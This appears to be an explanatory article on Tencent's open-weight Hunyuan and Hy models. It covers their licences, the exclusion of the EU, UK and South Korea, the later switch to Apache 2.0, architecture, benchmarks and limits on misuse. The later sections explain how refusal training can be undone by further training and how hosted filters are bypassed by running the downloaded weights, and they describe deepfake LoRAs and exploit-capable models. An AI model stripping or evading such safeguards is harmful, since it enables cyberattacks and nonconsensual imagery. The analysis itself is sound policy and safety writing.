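# Tencent's open-weight Hunyuan models: licences, safeguards and China's open-source AI debate

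## What Tencent released, and what "open" means here

Tencent is a Chinese technology company founded in Shenzhen in 1998 and listed in Hong Kong since 2004. It runs the messaging services Weixin (WeChat) and QQ, makes video games, and sells advertising, payment services and cloud computing. Hunyuan is its family of AI models for text, images, video and 3D objects. The newer language models use the shorter name Hy. Tencent runs these models in its own products, such as the chatbot Yuanbao, and sells access to them through its cloud service. Since 2024 it has also published many of them online for anyone to download.

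An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence allows and whether or not the developer has published anything else. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers the model learned in training, and engineers measure a model's size by how many it has. Anyone with a Tencent model's weights and a big enough computer can run the model, and train it further, without asking Tencent. "Open source" in the strict sense, which the Open Source Initiative defends, also requires terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the work for any purpose. Tencent calls all its releases open source, but most of those from 2024 and 2025 were only open-weight, because their licence forbade certain uses and gave no rights to people in the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea.

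A company can shut down an online service, but it cannot take back weights that people have downloaded. The download page for one recent Tencent model, *Hy4-preview*, links to four hosts: Hugging Face, ModelScope, GitCode and CNB. If Tencent deleted the files from all four, new visitors could not download them there, but existing copies would still work because a model running on its owner's machine does not need to contact Tencent. Ending someone's licence withdraws their legal permission but does not delete their copy.

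Size used to limit who could keep such a copy. *Introducing Hy4 Preview*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), puts that model's download at 1.56 terabytes. But in November 2026 Tencent published compressed versions of a smaller sibling, Hy4 flash, and the smallest cuts the weights from about 410 to 126 gibibytes. It runs on a Mac mini with 64 gigabytes of memory by fetching weights from storage as needed, according to *腾讯混元Hy4 flash开源GGUF量化权重 224B模型可跑在64GB Mac mini上* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A slightly larger version, at 145 gibibytes, stayed within 0.4 points of the original on four of Tencent's own tests.

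### The releases

The table gives parameter counts for the language models in billions (B). Where there are two figures, the first is the total and the second is the number used for each token (a word or part of a word).

| Date | Model | Type | Parameters (total / active) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Hunyuan-DiT | Image | – | Tencent's own |
| November 2024 | Hunyuan-Large | Text | 389B / 52B | Tencent's own |
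| November 2024 | Hunyuan3D-1 | 3D | – | Tencent non-commercial licence |
| 3 December 2024 | HunyuanVideo | Video | – | Community licence |
| 21 January 2025 | Hunyuan3D 2.0 | 3D | – | Community licence |
| By 1 July 2025 | Hunyuan-A13B | Text | 13B active | Tencent's own |
| 30 July 2025 | Small dense models | Text | 0.5B, 1.8B, 4B, 7B | Community licence |
| 28 September 2025 | HunyuanImage 3.0 | Image | – | Community licence |
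| 23 April 2026 | Hy3 preview | Text | 295B / 21B | Tencent Hy Community License |
| 6 July 2026 | Hy3 | Text | 295B / 21B | Open weights |
| 28 August 2026 | Hy4 preview | Text | 770B / 49B | Apache 2.0 |
| 18 November 2026 | Hy4 flash | Text, with image input | 224B / 12B | Tencent Hy License |
| 20 November 2026 | Hy4 | Text, with image and video input | 770B / 49B | Apache 2.0 |

"Community licence" is short for the Tencent Hunyuan Community License Agreement, which Tencent reissued with a new release date for successive models, including Hunyuan3D 2.0 (Tencent, 2025) and HunyuanImage 3.0 (Tencent, 2025). The HunyuanVideo copy appears in *Hunyuan License?*, a forum post by Arunderan, a user in the EU who asked whether it was legal to publish a video made with the model. The 3D line began on narrower terms. The licence file in the Hunyuan3D-1 repository, which Tencent later amended in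 *Update LICENSE.txt*, is titled "Tencent Hunyuan Non-Commercial License Agreement".

The language models' release dates come mostly from Tencent's model cards, the descriptive pages that accompany a download. Tencent's *Hunyuan 4B Pretrain* (2025) gives the dates for the small models, and Tencent's *Hy3 preview* gives the date for the first of the Hy line. Product Hunt's *Tencent Hy (formerly Hunyuan)* lists 1 July 2025 as the launch date of Hunyuan-A13B, and Artificial Analysis' *Hy3* dates the finished Hy3. Tencent adopted Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits commercial use and modification, with its largest models, but it still releases some models under its own terms. TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026) reports that Hy4 flash came out under a "Tencent Hy License" two days before Hy4.

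The table does not show that Tencent went from keeping its flagship model closed to releasing its weights. When it released Hunyuan-Large in 2024, Yuanbao was already running on a closed model with about a trillion parameters. In December 2025 Tencent announced HY 2.0, with 406 billion parameters, as a service on its cloud, in a post reproduced in Dataconomy's *Tencent releases Hunyuan 2.0 with 406B parameters* (2025). It launched its next flagship, Hy4, as a service on 4 November 2026 and promised the weights within days (Tencent, 2026). It released them on 20 November. 凤凰网's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026) reported that every language model in the Hy series then had open weights, though its list begins with Hy3 preview.

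### Inside Hunyuan-Large

Hunyuan-Large is the release Tencent documented most fully, and its design explains why these models have two sizes. A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer first combines information across tokens, then passes each token separately through a feed-forward network, which holds most of the parameters. A "dense" model uses that whole network for every token. A mixture of experts replaces it with several parallel networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

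*Hunyuan-Large* (Sun, Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 64 layers, each with 17 experts. One expert is shared, so it processes every token and learns what all text has in common. The other 16 are specialised, and a router scores them for each token and picks the highest. The model has 389 billion parameters, of which 52 billion are used for each token. If all experts are the same size, with *e* billion parameters each across all layers, and *s* billion parameters lie outside the experts, then *s* + 17*e* = 389 and *s* + 2*e* = 52, which makes *e* about 22.5 and *s* about 7. Experts therefore make up roughly 98 percent of the model, and 15 of the 17 are unused for any given token. Each token takes as much computation as in a 52-billion-parameter model, but the owner needs storage for all 389 billion parameters.

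If the router sends too many tokens to the same expert during training, the usual remedy is to cap each expert's load and discard the surplus. Sun and colleagues instead reassign the surplus at random to experts with spare capacity, which they call recycle routing. They also train the specialised experts at about 0.31 times the shared expert's learning rate, because each specialised expert sees only around a sixteenth of the tokens.

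The choice of 52 billion came from a scaling experiment. Sun and colleagues trained a series of small models, with between 10 million and 1 billion active parameters, and estimated the computation *C* for a model with *N* active parameters and *D* training tokens as

C ≈ 9.59 · N · D + 2.3 × 10⁸ · D.

Tencent extrapolated from the best small models at each compute budget and estimated an optimum of 58.1 billion active parameters and 5.6 trillion training tokens. The curve is flat near the optimum, so Tencent could choose 52 billion parameters and 7 trillion tokens instead.

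Nearly 1.5 trillion of those 7 trillion tokens were synthetic, meaning they were generated by other models. The team used a model to generate questions and tasks from web pages, code and books. It then rewrote the tasks to be clearer and harder, used specialised models to answer them, and discarded weak answers. Filters included a critic model and a check on whether several generated answers to the same question agreed. The synthetic data was meant to add material where natural text is scarce, especially in mathematics and programming.

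Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight family, was the standard comparison at the time. Its largest member was a dense model with 405 billion parameters. In Tencent's published scores, the chat version of Hunyuan-Large beat that model on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge (89.9 to 87.3), and on the mathematics test MATH (77.4 to 73.8). It lost clearly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (42.4 to 51.1). The paper's abstract fairly describes the performance as "comparable", which was a respectable result for a model with an eighth of the active parameters. The later Hy4 preview scores much higher, with 92.3 on GPQA Diamond according to its Hugging Face page.

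### Where Hy4 stands

Hy4 keeps the same basic design on a larger scale. According to the preview's model card, nearly every layer has 256 specialised experts, and each token uses eight of them plus a shared one. Total parameters have almost doubled since Hunyuan-Large, while active parameters have fallen from 52 billion to 49 billion. The model accepts about a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026), and it can operate a computer through its graphical interface or by typed commands.

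Tencent mostly compares Hy4 with other Chinese models. In a blind test involving 213 finance professionals and 579 financial tasks, Tencent reports average scores of 3.04 for Hy4, 2.97 for a DeepSeek model, and 2.68 each for Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3. These results make Hy4 a strong open-weight model but give little indication of how it compares with closed models.

Agent Arena is a leaderboard based on long tasks that real users set for AI agents. In early November 2026, Hy4 ranked first among Chinese models there and 13th overall, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4拿下Arena中国模型第一，实验室排名全球第五但单模型列第13* (2026), which drew on more than 12,000 sessions. The twelve models above it were all from outside China. Some headlines said "fifth in the world", but that was Tencent's rank among laboratories, which is higher than Hy4's rank among models because one laboratory can hold several of the top places. Hy4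 did better on price. A typical task cost $0.57, compared with $1.47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its highest setting, and no rival scored higher for less.

Hy4 is near the front of the open-weight models but behind the best closed ones. Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) reports that the Hunyuan team conceded in a Reddit question session that Hy4 has significant room for improvement, especially in the later stages of training. The team is planning a much larger successor.

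### What Tencent kept back

Anyone who wants to study or repeat the process that produced a model's weights needs more than the weights themselves. The European Open Source AI Index, a database run from the Netherlands, checks for the other things one by one. Its entry on the 7-billion-parameter model of July 2025, *Hunyuan* (2026), records that Tencent released the weights of both the base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the version tuned to follow instructions.

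Both rows for training data are blank. Nobody outside Tencent can check what data the model was trained on, look for copyrighted or private text in it, or find out whether test questions leaked into it. Tencent also provides no datasheet, a structured description of the data, which makes this worse.

The index lists training code as available, which is a little generous. Tencent's published instructions show how to fine-tune the finished model on one's own examples with LLaMA-Factory, a common third-party tool. They help businesses adapt the model but don't help researchers rebuild it from scratch.

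The index's entry gives a mixed picture of documentation. The code is well explained, the architecture is public and the model card has the necessary detail, but the index's editors found no preprint or peer-reviewed paper. Documentation varies across the Hunyuan models. Hunyuan-Large has a long technical paper, and Hy4 came with a system card on its safety testing. The Hunyuan-Large paper describes the kinds of training data and the methods used, but does not release the data. Switching to an Apache 2.0 licence makes a model free to use and modify, but does not by itself disclose how the model was made.

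### Why give models away?

Tencent's stated reasons for releasing its models openly are public-spirited. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2024 that open models "greatly promote the spreading of technology", and Tencent says in the Hunyuan-Large card that it hopes to inspire other researchers. By 2026 Tencent had added a more practical reason. In the card for Hy4 preview, it says it "would rather ship early and hear what breaks", which leaves some of the testing to outside users, and it credits this approach with making Hy3 substantially better.

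The commercial interest is clearest in 3D. Tencent began publishing 3D models in November 2024, and a year later they had passed 3 million downloads on Hugging Face. Tencent (2025) gave that figure when it opened its 3D engine to users worldwide and its cloud interface to foreign businesses, with 200 free credits to start. More than 150 companies in mainland China had already connected through Tencent Cloud, including the game-software supplier Unity China and the 3D-printer maker Bambu Lab. The free models had made the name known to the people most likely to pay. Tencent also makes games, so it can use 3D generation itself, and it trained Hy4 with its in-house game developers to work with the Unreal, Unity and Godot engines.

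Tencent loses few customers by giving away the weights of its large language models, because so few people can run them. Its sample command for Hy4 preview spreads the model over eight graphics processors. Renting Hy4 flash costs 0.5 yuan per million tokens read and 2 yuan per million written. On 2 December 2026 Tencent announced that the Hy4 series had passed 100 trillion tokens in a day, according to 凤凰网's *腾讯混元Hy4系列单日调用量破100万亿，flash上线首日已破50万亿* (2026). Hugging Face has shown 2,123 downloads in a month for Hy4 preview and 422 for Hunyuan-Large. Downloads and tokens are not directly comparable, since one download can serve a whole company. Still, the free weights seem to work mainly as an advertisement for the paid service, at least until compressed versions like those for Hy4 flash catch on.

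In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company much smaller than Tencent, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 and became world-famous within days. In February Tencent added R1 to Yuanbao, alongside its own models. Tencent had begun its own open releases before R1. Four of those in the table came earlier, and Hunyuan3D 2.0 followed R1 by a single day, too soon to be a response. DeepSeek's success in giving away its best model may well have helped persuade Tencent to release its flagship as well as its lesser models, though the dates alone are not enough to establish that. DeepSeek's technical influence is clearer, because the Hy team names DeepSeek and GLM as the inspiration for Hy4 preview's architecture. The model's attention mechanism, the part that lets tokens exchange information, is adapted from one that DeepSeek had published.

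## The community licence, clause by clause

The community licence has nine sections of terms, followed by an "Exhibit A" that lists forbidden uses. Tencent (2025) publishes the Hunyuan3D 2.0 version with the model's files. The HunyuanImage 3.0 version (Tencent, 2025) and the HunyuanVideo licence of December 2024 match it almost word for word, but one of the few differences matters a good deal to businesses.

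### The nine sections

A person accepts the community licence by clicking to agree, or by using, copying, modifying or displaying any part of the model, even through another company's online service.

Tencent gives licensees a free, non-exclusive right in section 2 to use, copy, distribute and modify the model "for the Territory only". The Territory is the whole world except the EU, the UK and South Korea. Section 5(c) applies the same limit to the model's outputs, which users may not use or display outside the Territory.

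Section 3 requires anyone who passes the model on to give it only to recipients in the Territory, include a copy of the licence and mark any files they have changed. Under section 5(a), they must also write the use restrictions into their own agreement with the recipient. In the Hunyuan3D 2.0 and HunyuanImage 3.0 versions, anyone who builds a service on the model must tell its users who runs it and state that Tencent has no connection with it. This requirement seems slightly at odds with another clause in section 3, which encourages developers to label their products "Powered by Tencent Hunyuan". Tencent's HunyuanVideo licence has no such requirement.

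Under Section 4, a company with more than 100 million monthly users must ask Tencent for a separate licence to use HunyuanVideo or HunyuanImage 3.0, and Tencent may refuse. For Hunyuan3D 2.0 the threshold is 1 million, low enough to include the maker of a moderately successful mobile game, and games companies are natural customers for Tencent's paid 3D service. The count covers all of a company's products, including those that don't use the model, but only in the calendar month before the model's release, so a company that passes the threshold later does not need to ask.

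Section 5(b) forbids using the model or its outputs to improve any other AI model.

Under section 6, users own the modifications they make, and Tencent claims no rights in outputs. Users must defend Tencent and cover its losses if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model. Anyone who sues over intellectual property in the model or its outputs loses the licence on the day they file, even if the defendant is not Tencent. An illustrator who used HunyuanImage and sued another user for generating a copy of her work would lose her right to use the model.

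Tencent disclaims warranties and liability in section 7. Under section 8, it can end the licence if the user breaks any term. The user must then promptly delete the model, but remains responsible for covering claims against Tencent. Under section 9, the courts of Hong Kong hear all disputes and apply Hong Kong law.

The licensor has changed since 2024. The HunyuanVideo licence named THL A29 Limited, a Tencent company that no longer exists. In a note in the Hunyuan3D 2.0 licence, Tencent tells readers to treat every earlier copy as if it named whichever Tencent company owns the rights. It is unclear whether a note in a later licence can change a contract that someone has already accepted.

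### The acceptable use policy

Exhibit A has 20 items, grouped here by kind of harm.

| Kind of harm | What users may not do |
|---|---|
| Deception | Spread verifiably false information to harm others or influence elections; create fake reviews or other false engagement; publish machine-generated content without a clear label; impersonate someone without consent |
| Violence and war | Plan, promote or carry out violent extremism or terrorism; use the model for military purposes |
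| Cyberattack | Make or spread malware or anything else meant to harm electronic systems |
| Harm to individuals | Exploit or harm minors; defame or harass people; generate or spread personal information in order to hurt someone |
| Discrimination and manipulation | Discriminate by protected characteristics, social behaviour or predicted personality; exploit a group's vulnerabilities to distort behaviour harmfully |
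| High-stakes decisions | Automate decisions in areas such as policing, migration, medicine, credit or housing; practise a profession without a licence |
| General | Break any law; harm oneself or others, directly or with outputs; bypass Tencent's safeguards; offend the moral standards of other countries; use the model outside the Territory |

None of the licence's use restrictions mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though someone who used a Hunyuan model to help make a nerve agent would break the general rules against harm and illegality, and perhaps the one on terrorism. Other restrictions, such as the one on moral standards, are too broad to follow. These standards differ between countries, so hardly any picture or essay on religion or sex could respect all of them.

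The item on exploiting vulnerabilities closely follows a ban in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, although the licence grants no rights in the EU. Tencent probably took the item from the OpenRAIL licences, which other AI developers had used since 2022.

Almost everything in Exhibit A concerns safety, apart from the ban on use outside the Territory, but the licence's nine sections mostly protect Tencent. The user threshold keeps large rivals from using the models without Tencent's consent, and section 5(b) bars competitors from using them to improve their own models. The clauses on lawsuits, liability and Hong Kong courts limit the company's legal costs. The rule on naming the real provider protects its reputation, though it also helps consumers know whom to complain to. Of the nine sections, only 5(a), which requires users to pass on the restrictions, does much for safety.

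### Three cases

Suppose a studio in Berlin wants to publish a film made with HunyuanVideo. Tencent claims no rights in the model's outputs, but it grants no right to run the model in Germany and forbids displaying the film there. A contractor in California may generate the footage for the studio but may not show it in Germany. Read literally, section 5(c) also bars a licensed American from posting a clip on a website that people in Germany can open.

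Tencent might struggle to enforce this against the studio. If the studio only shows the film and never uses the model, it may never have accepted the contract, and Tencent has disclaimed any rights in the footage itself. If the studio runs the model in Berlin, it has no licence. Tencent could then claim infringement of its rights in the software and weights, although how far copyright protects weights is unsettled. A careful lawyer would tell the studio to use another model. Arunderan, the forum user who asked about publishing a HunyuanVideo clip from the EU, had heard a rumour that one video-maker had taken a video down over the licence.

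A US app needs a separate licence from Tencent to use HunyuanImage 3.0 if it had more than 100 million monthly users in August 2025, the month before the model's release. An app that had 90 million then and has since grown to 150 million does not need one. For Hunyuan3D 2.0, the threshold is 1 million monthly users in December 2024.

The licence is most awkwardly drafted where it covers laboratories that train their own models on Hunyuan's outputs. Section 5(b) forbids using the outputs to improve "any other AI model", but exempts "Model Derivatives" of Hunyuan. Tencent's definition of a Model Derivative includes a model trained on Hunyuan's outputs to make it perform similarly, a technique called distillation. A laboratory therefore seems to be allowed to train a model to imitate Hunyuan. It owns the resulting model, but the territory clause and the acceptable use policy still apply to it.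 A laboratory that only adds some Hunyuan outputs to the training data of an unrelated model breaks section 5(b). It could argue that its model has become a derivative, but it would then have to accept Tencent's terms for the whole model and could not release it under an open-source licence.

### Why leave out the EU, the UK and South Korea?

Tencent gives no reason for the territory clause in any of the three licences. The usual explanation is that it wanted to avoid the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act.

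The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and its duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider?* (2025) summarises the European Commission's guidance on who must comply. As a rule, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, it can perform a wide range of tasks, and it can generate either language or images or video from text. Hunyuan-Large qualifies. By Tencent's own formula, its training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations (9.59 × 52 billion parameters × 7 trillion tokens), roughly 35 times the threshold.

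The provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, in which case the provider must also test for serious risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

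Open-source developers have lighter duties. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* mentions two conditions, a free and open-source licence and a degree of transparency. Under the Act, the licence must allow people to use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A developer that meets these conditions need not provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies, or appoint an EU representative. It must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, and it loses the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. Tencent could hardly have claimed the exemption under the community licence, because that licence restricts who may use the model, where and for what.

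A licence clause can sometimes keep a developer outside the Act. If a company builds a foreign developer's model into a product and offers it in the EU, the developer normally counts as the model's provider. According to Weil, the company becomes the provider instead if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded EU use. Tencent states its exclusion clearly, in capital letters at the top of the licence.

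Direct downloads are harder to exclude, because uploading a model to a public site for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, even if it is free. Tencent added a setting called "extra_gated_eu_disallowed" to its Hugging Face page for Hunyuan3D 2.0, and *HunyuanVideo-1.5* (2025) has the same setting. This would help Tencent argue that it was not offering the files to Europeans. The clause gives Tencent a good argument, but the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) warned soon after their publication that important questions remained open.

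Some evidence suggests that Tencent had these two laws in mind. In its *AI Service Terms* (2025), last updated that October, Tencent Cloud told customers to follow applicable laws but didn't name any. In another version, it names the EU AI Act and the South Korea AI Basic Act.

The dates make regulation a less convincing explanation for South Korea's exclusion. The National Assembly passed the Basic Act on 26 December 2024, three weeks after Tencent had excluded the country in the HunyuanVideo licence, and the Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to label generated content and large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. Tencent may have anticipated the Act, since the bill was already before the Assembly. Regulation also doesn't easily explain why Tencent excluded the EU from the licence for its 3D models. These models produce 3D shapes, which are not among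 the kinds of output in the Commission's test, so they probably fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models.

The UK has no comparable statute, but in July 2024 its new government promised to legislate on the most powerful models, and Tencent's lawyers may have seen that as a risk that autumn. Data protection law is another possible reason for the exclusions. The UK kept the EU's privacy rules after Brexit, and South Korea's are strict enough for the EU to recognise as adequate, so a developer that had trained on personal data from the web might fear claims in all three jurisdictions. But the EU has also recognised Japan's rules as adequate, and Tencent did not exclude Japan.

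Tencent still sought customers in these markets. In July 2025 Tencent Cloud was promoting Hunyuan to South Korean businesses. In March 2026 the head of Tencent Cloud Europe announced a deal to supply its hosted 3D model to CGTrader, an online marketplace for 3D objects, although the community licence gave Europeans no right to run the Hunyuan3D weights themselves. Tencent gets paid for a hosted service and can filter it or switch it off, which makes it easier to comply with the law.

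The most likely explanation is that in late 2024 Tencent's lawyers listed the places where AI or privacy law looked most troublesome, and the company then copied the list from model to model. It certainly copied the rest of the text, since the HunyuanImage 3.0 licence still names HunyuanImage 2.1 in its definition of the model. Fear of the AI Act explains the EU's place on the list well and South Korea's fairly well, but it does not explain the UK's.

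### The Llama precedent

Tencent had an obvious model in Meta's licence for Llama. Meta introduced a user threshold in 2023, in nearly the same words as Tencent's, but set it at 700 million, which only a handful of companies exceed. In September 2024, with Llama 3.2, Meta withheld its multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, from people and companies based in the EU. Tencent's territory clause followed within months and went much further by covering every kind of model, adding two countries and extending to outputs, whereas Meta let Europeans use finished products that contained the restricted models. In July 2024, Meta had also dropped its ban on using Llama's outputs to train other models, asking only that such models carry "Llama" in their names. Its use policy for Llama 3.2, unlike Tencent's, refers to biological and chemical weapons. Meta also said it was holding models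 back from Europe because regulation there was unpredictable. It later refused to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported.

### The move to Apache 2.0

Hy3 preview still came under Tencent's own terms. Tencent switched to Apache 2.0 with the finished Hy3, released in July 2026, and Hy4 followed.

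This removed the territory clause, the user threshold, the ban on improving other models, the duty to cover claims against Tencent and the choice of Hong Kong courts. A German studio may now write scripts with Hy4, developers may build apps of any size on it, and a laboratory may train other models on its outputs. The remaining obligations are light. People who pass the model on must include the licence and existing notices and mark the files they change. They get no right to Tencent's trademarks, and they lose their patent licence if they sue claiming that the model infringes a patent.

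Tencent also dropped the acceptable use policy, including its bans on malware, impersonation and military use. Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses, and adding a binding one would have made it a different licence.

On Hy3's Hugging Face page, a user in the EU called ilintar thanked Tencent for "listening to the feedback" and lifting the EU block. In its announcement, Tencent said it was committed to openness and was working with Cafe24, a South Korean e-commerce platform, to offer Hy3 through Cafe24's services.

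The timing is hard to explain if Tencent simply wanted to avoid the two laws. South Korea's Act had been in force for more than five months when Hy3 came out, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models less than four weeks later, on 2 August 2026. The EU's open-source exemption may explain the timing, since Tencent could enter the EU with lighter duties under Apache 2.0, though it would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

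The exemption also depends on how much computation went into training. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Hy3 would reach the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 79 trillion training tokens, and the larger Hy4 after about 34 trillion. If Hy4 was trained on more than that, Tencent has the full set of duties even under Apache 2.0.

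Tencent did not relicense its other models when it changed the terms for Hy3 and Hy4. It released HunyuanVideo 1.5 in November 2025 under the community licence with the same three exclusions, and the European Open Source AI Index's *HunyuanVideo* lists it under those terms. The licences for HunyuanImage 3.0 and Hunyuan3D 2.1 have the same exclusions. Tencent chooses terms model by model, as it did with Hy4 flash, so anyone who wants to use a newer image, video or 3D model has to check the licence in that model's download folder.

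## What restrains misuse once the weights are public

*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that people can use open weights for cyberattacks and other harmful purposes. A licence can forbid such misuse. Tencent can also make it harder by training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering traffic on its own servers, delaying the release of the weights, or leaving dangerous material out of the training data.

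### Licences, refusals and filters

A licence restrains people who have something to lose. It gives Tencent grounds to sue a company that breaks the terms, or to ask a website to take down a copy, and a company with lawyers will usually comply before Tencent has to do either. A ransomware gang already breaks criminal law, so a licence won't deter it. Tencent would also have to find out about the misuse, which is hard when the model runs on someone else's machine. A third party, AMAImedia, already has a Hugging Face page with a copy of Tencent's model card for Hy4 preview, compressed weights and instructions for running the model as a local agent. Even if Tencent did discover misuse, Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses for it to enforce.

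Refusal training remains in the weights after release. The developer shows the model many examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. This stops casual users and people acting on impulse, but anyone who has the weights can undo it with further training. With Hy4 they don't need to, because, according to 凤凰网, Tencent released the pretrained base model as well as the tuned one. Base models normally have no refusal training.

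Filters on a hosted service are stronger, but only while people use the model through that service. The provider checks each request and answer on its own machines, can change the rules quickly, and can close the accounts of people who keep making prohibited requests. OpenAI restricted its GPT-6 Astra to reviewing and patching code after the model developed exploits in tests, including two for previously unknown flaws, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). Tencent can filter Hy4 in the same way for customers of its cloud and chatbot, but a user whose requests it blocks can download the weights and run the model without the filter.

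### Waiting before release

Delaying a model's release helps only if defenders use the time. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview from release after the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and browsers. It worked with 45 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, in a defensive programme called Project Glasswing. Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026), a post on its security blog that month, relayed a prediction that open-weight models might catch up within six months. If they did, every ransomware group could turn software flaws into attacks quickly and cheaply.

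Tencent's own delays between launching a model and releasing its weights have been much shorter. It launched Hy4 preview and released the weights on the same day in August (Tencent, 2026). TechNode reported a two-day gap for Hy4 flash, and the gap for Hy4 was sixteen days. Sixteen days of live use can expose an embarrassing fault in a model, but software makers can't patch much in that time. The delay for Hy4 also gave less protection than it might have, because anyone could already download a preview of the same size.

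### What Tencent disclosed in 2024 and 2025

Tencent published no safety test results in its papers on Hunyuan-Large or HunyuanVideo. The Hunyuan-Large paper reports scores on many benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions, but none measures whether the model refuses harmful requests or could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

Tencent had 60 professional evaluators compare HunyuanVideo's clips with those of rival models on more than 1,500 prompts. They judged how well each clip matched the prompt, how natural the movement was and how good the picture looked. The paper includes no test of whether the model would produce sexual images of a real person, though that was the most predictable misuse of a free video generator.

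Tencent may have run safety tests privately, and China already required a security assessment for public chatbots, but other developers were publishing their tests by then. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3.1, Meta reported that 62 volunteers attempted hacking challenges with and without the model, which gave them no significant benefit. The paper also covered chemical and biological weapons. Tencent compared Hunyuan-Large with Llama 3.1 on academic tests but did not publish tests for these kinds of misuse.

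### Deepfakes made with HunyuanVideo

The best-documented misuse of a Hunyuan model is making deepfakes. *The Rise of Hunyuan Video Deepfakes* (Martin Anderson, 2025) describes hobbyists who had trained HunyuanVideo to reproduce particular celebrities within about three months of its release. They used LoRAs, small add-on files that anyone can train on a modest set of pictures or clips and then share. Many of these files appeared on Civitai, a website for exchanging image and video models.

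Much of this misuse broke the licence, because Tencent's acceptable use policy forbids impersonating people without their consent. Pressure from payment processors had some effect where the licence did not, leading Civitai to ban models of real people in May 2025. In July the news site 404 Media reported, in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, that users had re-uploaded thousands of the deleted files, made for various generators, to Hugging Face.

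Filtering the training data would not have helped much here, because a hobbyist with a few dozen photographs could have taught HunyuanVideo to depict a celebrity even if Tencent had removed every celebrity from the data. Leaving knowledge out of a model is a good defence only when that knowledge is hard to find or there is too much of it to teach easily. Whether hacking knowledge meets either condition therefore matters a great deal for Hy4.

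### What Tencent left out of Hy4

In November 2026 Tencent said that it had limited Hy4's cybersecurity training to defensive material. According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), it filtered out exploit development (writing code that uses a flaw to break into a system), reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and penetration testing (attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find weak points). The team kept data on repairing flaws and on writing proofs of concept, which are small programs or inputs that trigger a flaw to show that it is real, according to 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！抢先实测操作微信、3D建模，价格看齐DeepSeek，昇腾生态已联动* (2026).

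Tencent's stated aim, according to 智东西, was to avoid *raising* Hy4's potential for attack. Techkoll's *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (2026), an AI-written Swedish summary of other outlets' reporting, goes much further and claims that Tencent removed the model's ability to hack. Nothing in Tencent's description supports that claim.

The filter's effect depends largely on which stage of training it covered. A language model is first trained on vast amounts of web pages and code, which normally include security blogs, published exploits and lecture notes on hacking. If Tencent filtered only the specialised security tasks added later, Hy4 will still have been trained on much of this material. Reuters and 智东西 both refer to training in general, so it is unclear from their reports whether the filter also covered the first stage.

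Even a thorough filter would leave the general skills that hacking depends on. Tencent reports that Hy4, working with its research agent Hyra 2.0, found the bottlenecks in the software Tencent uses to train smaller models and raised that software's throughput by 20.1 percent. A model that can work out why a large, unfamiliar system runs slowly has many of the skills needed to find its security flaws.

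Tencent's distinction between defence and attack is also a fine one. Tencent (2026) tested its own security agent on CyberGym, a public benchmark of AI systems' cybersecurity capability that consists of 1,506 old flaws in real software. For each flaw, the agent receives the source code and a description of the problem, and must produce a working proof of concept. Tencent counts this skill as defensive, but OpenAI blocks requests for proof-of-concept exploits on its hosted model.

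Tencent's line still has some merit. Many proofs of concept only crash a program, and turning a crash into control of the machine can take an expert weeks because modern operating systems have several layers of protection against it. Developers also need a way to check that a flaw exists and that the repair has worked. But for other flaws, turning a proof of concept into an attack takes almost no work. If a website lets visitors insert commands into its database, a harmless demonstration and a theft may differ by a few words.

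### Putting the knowledge back

The best evidence that filtering training data can withstand an attacker comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about dangerous biology. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered ones on the dangerous topics and about as well on everything else.

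The team then attacked its own models by training them on as many as 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models whose safeguards had been added after training. That is a strong result, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and a determined group could train on more. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt.

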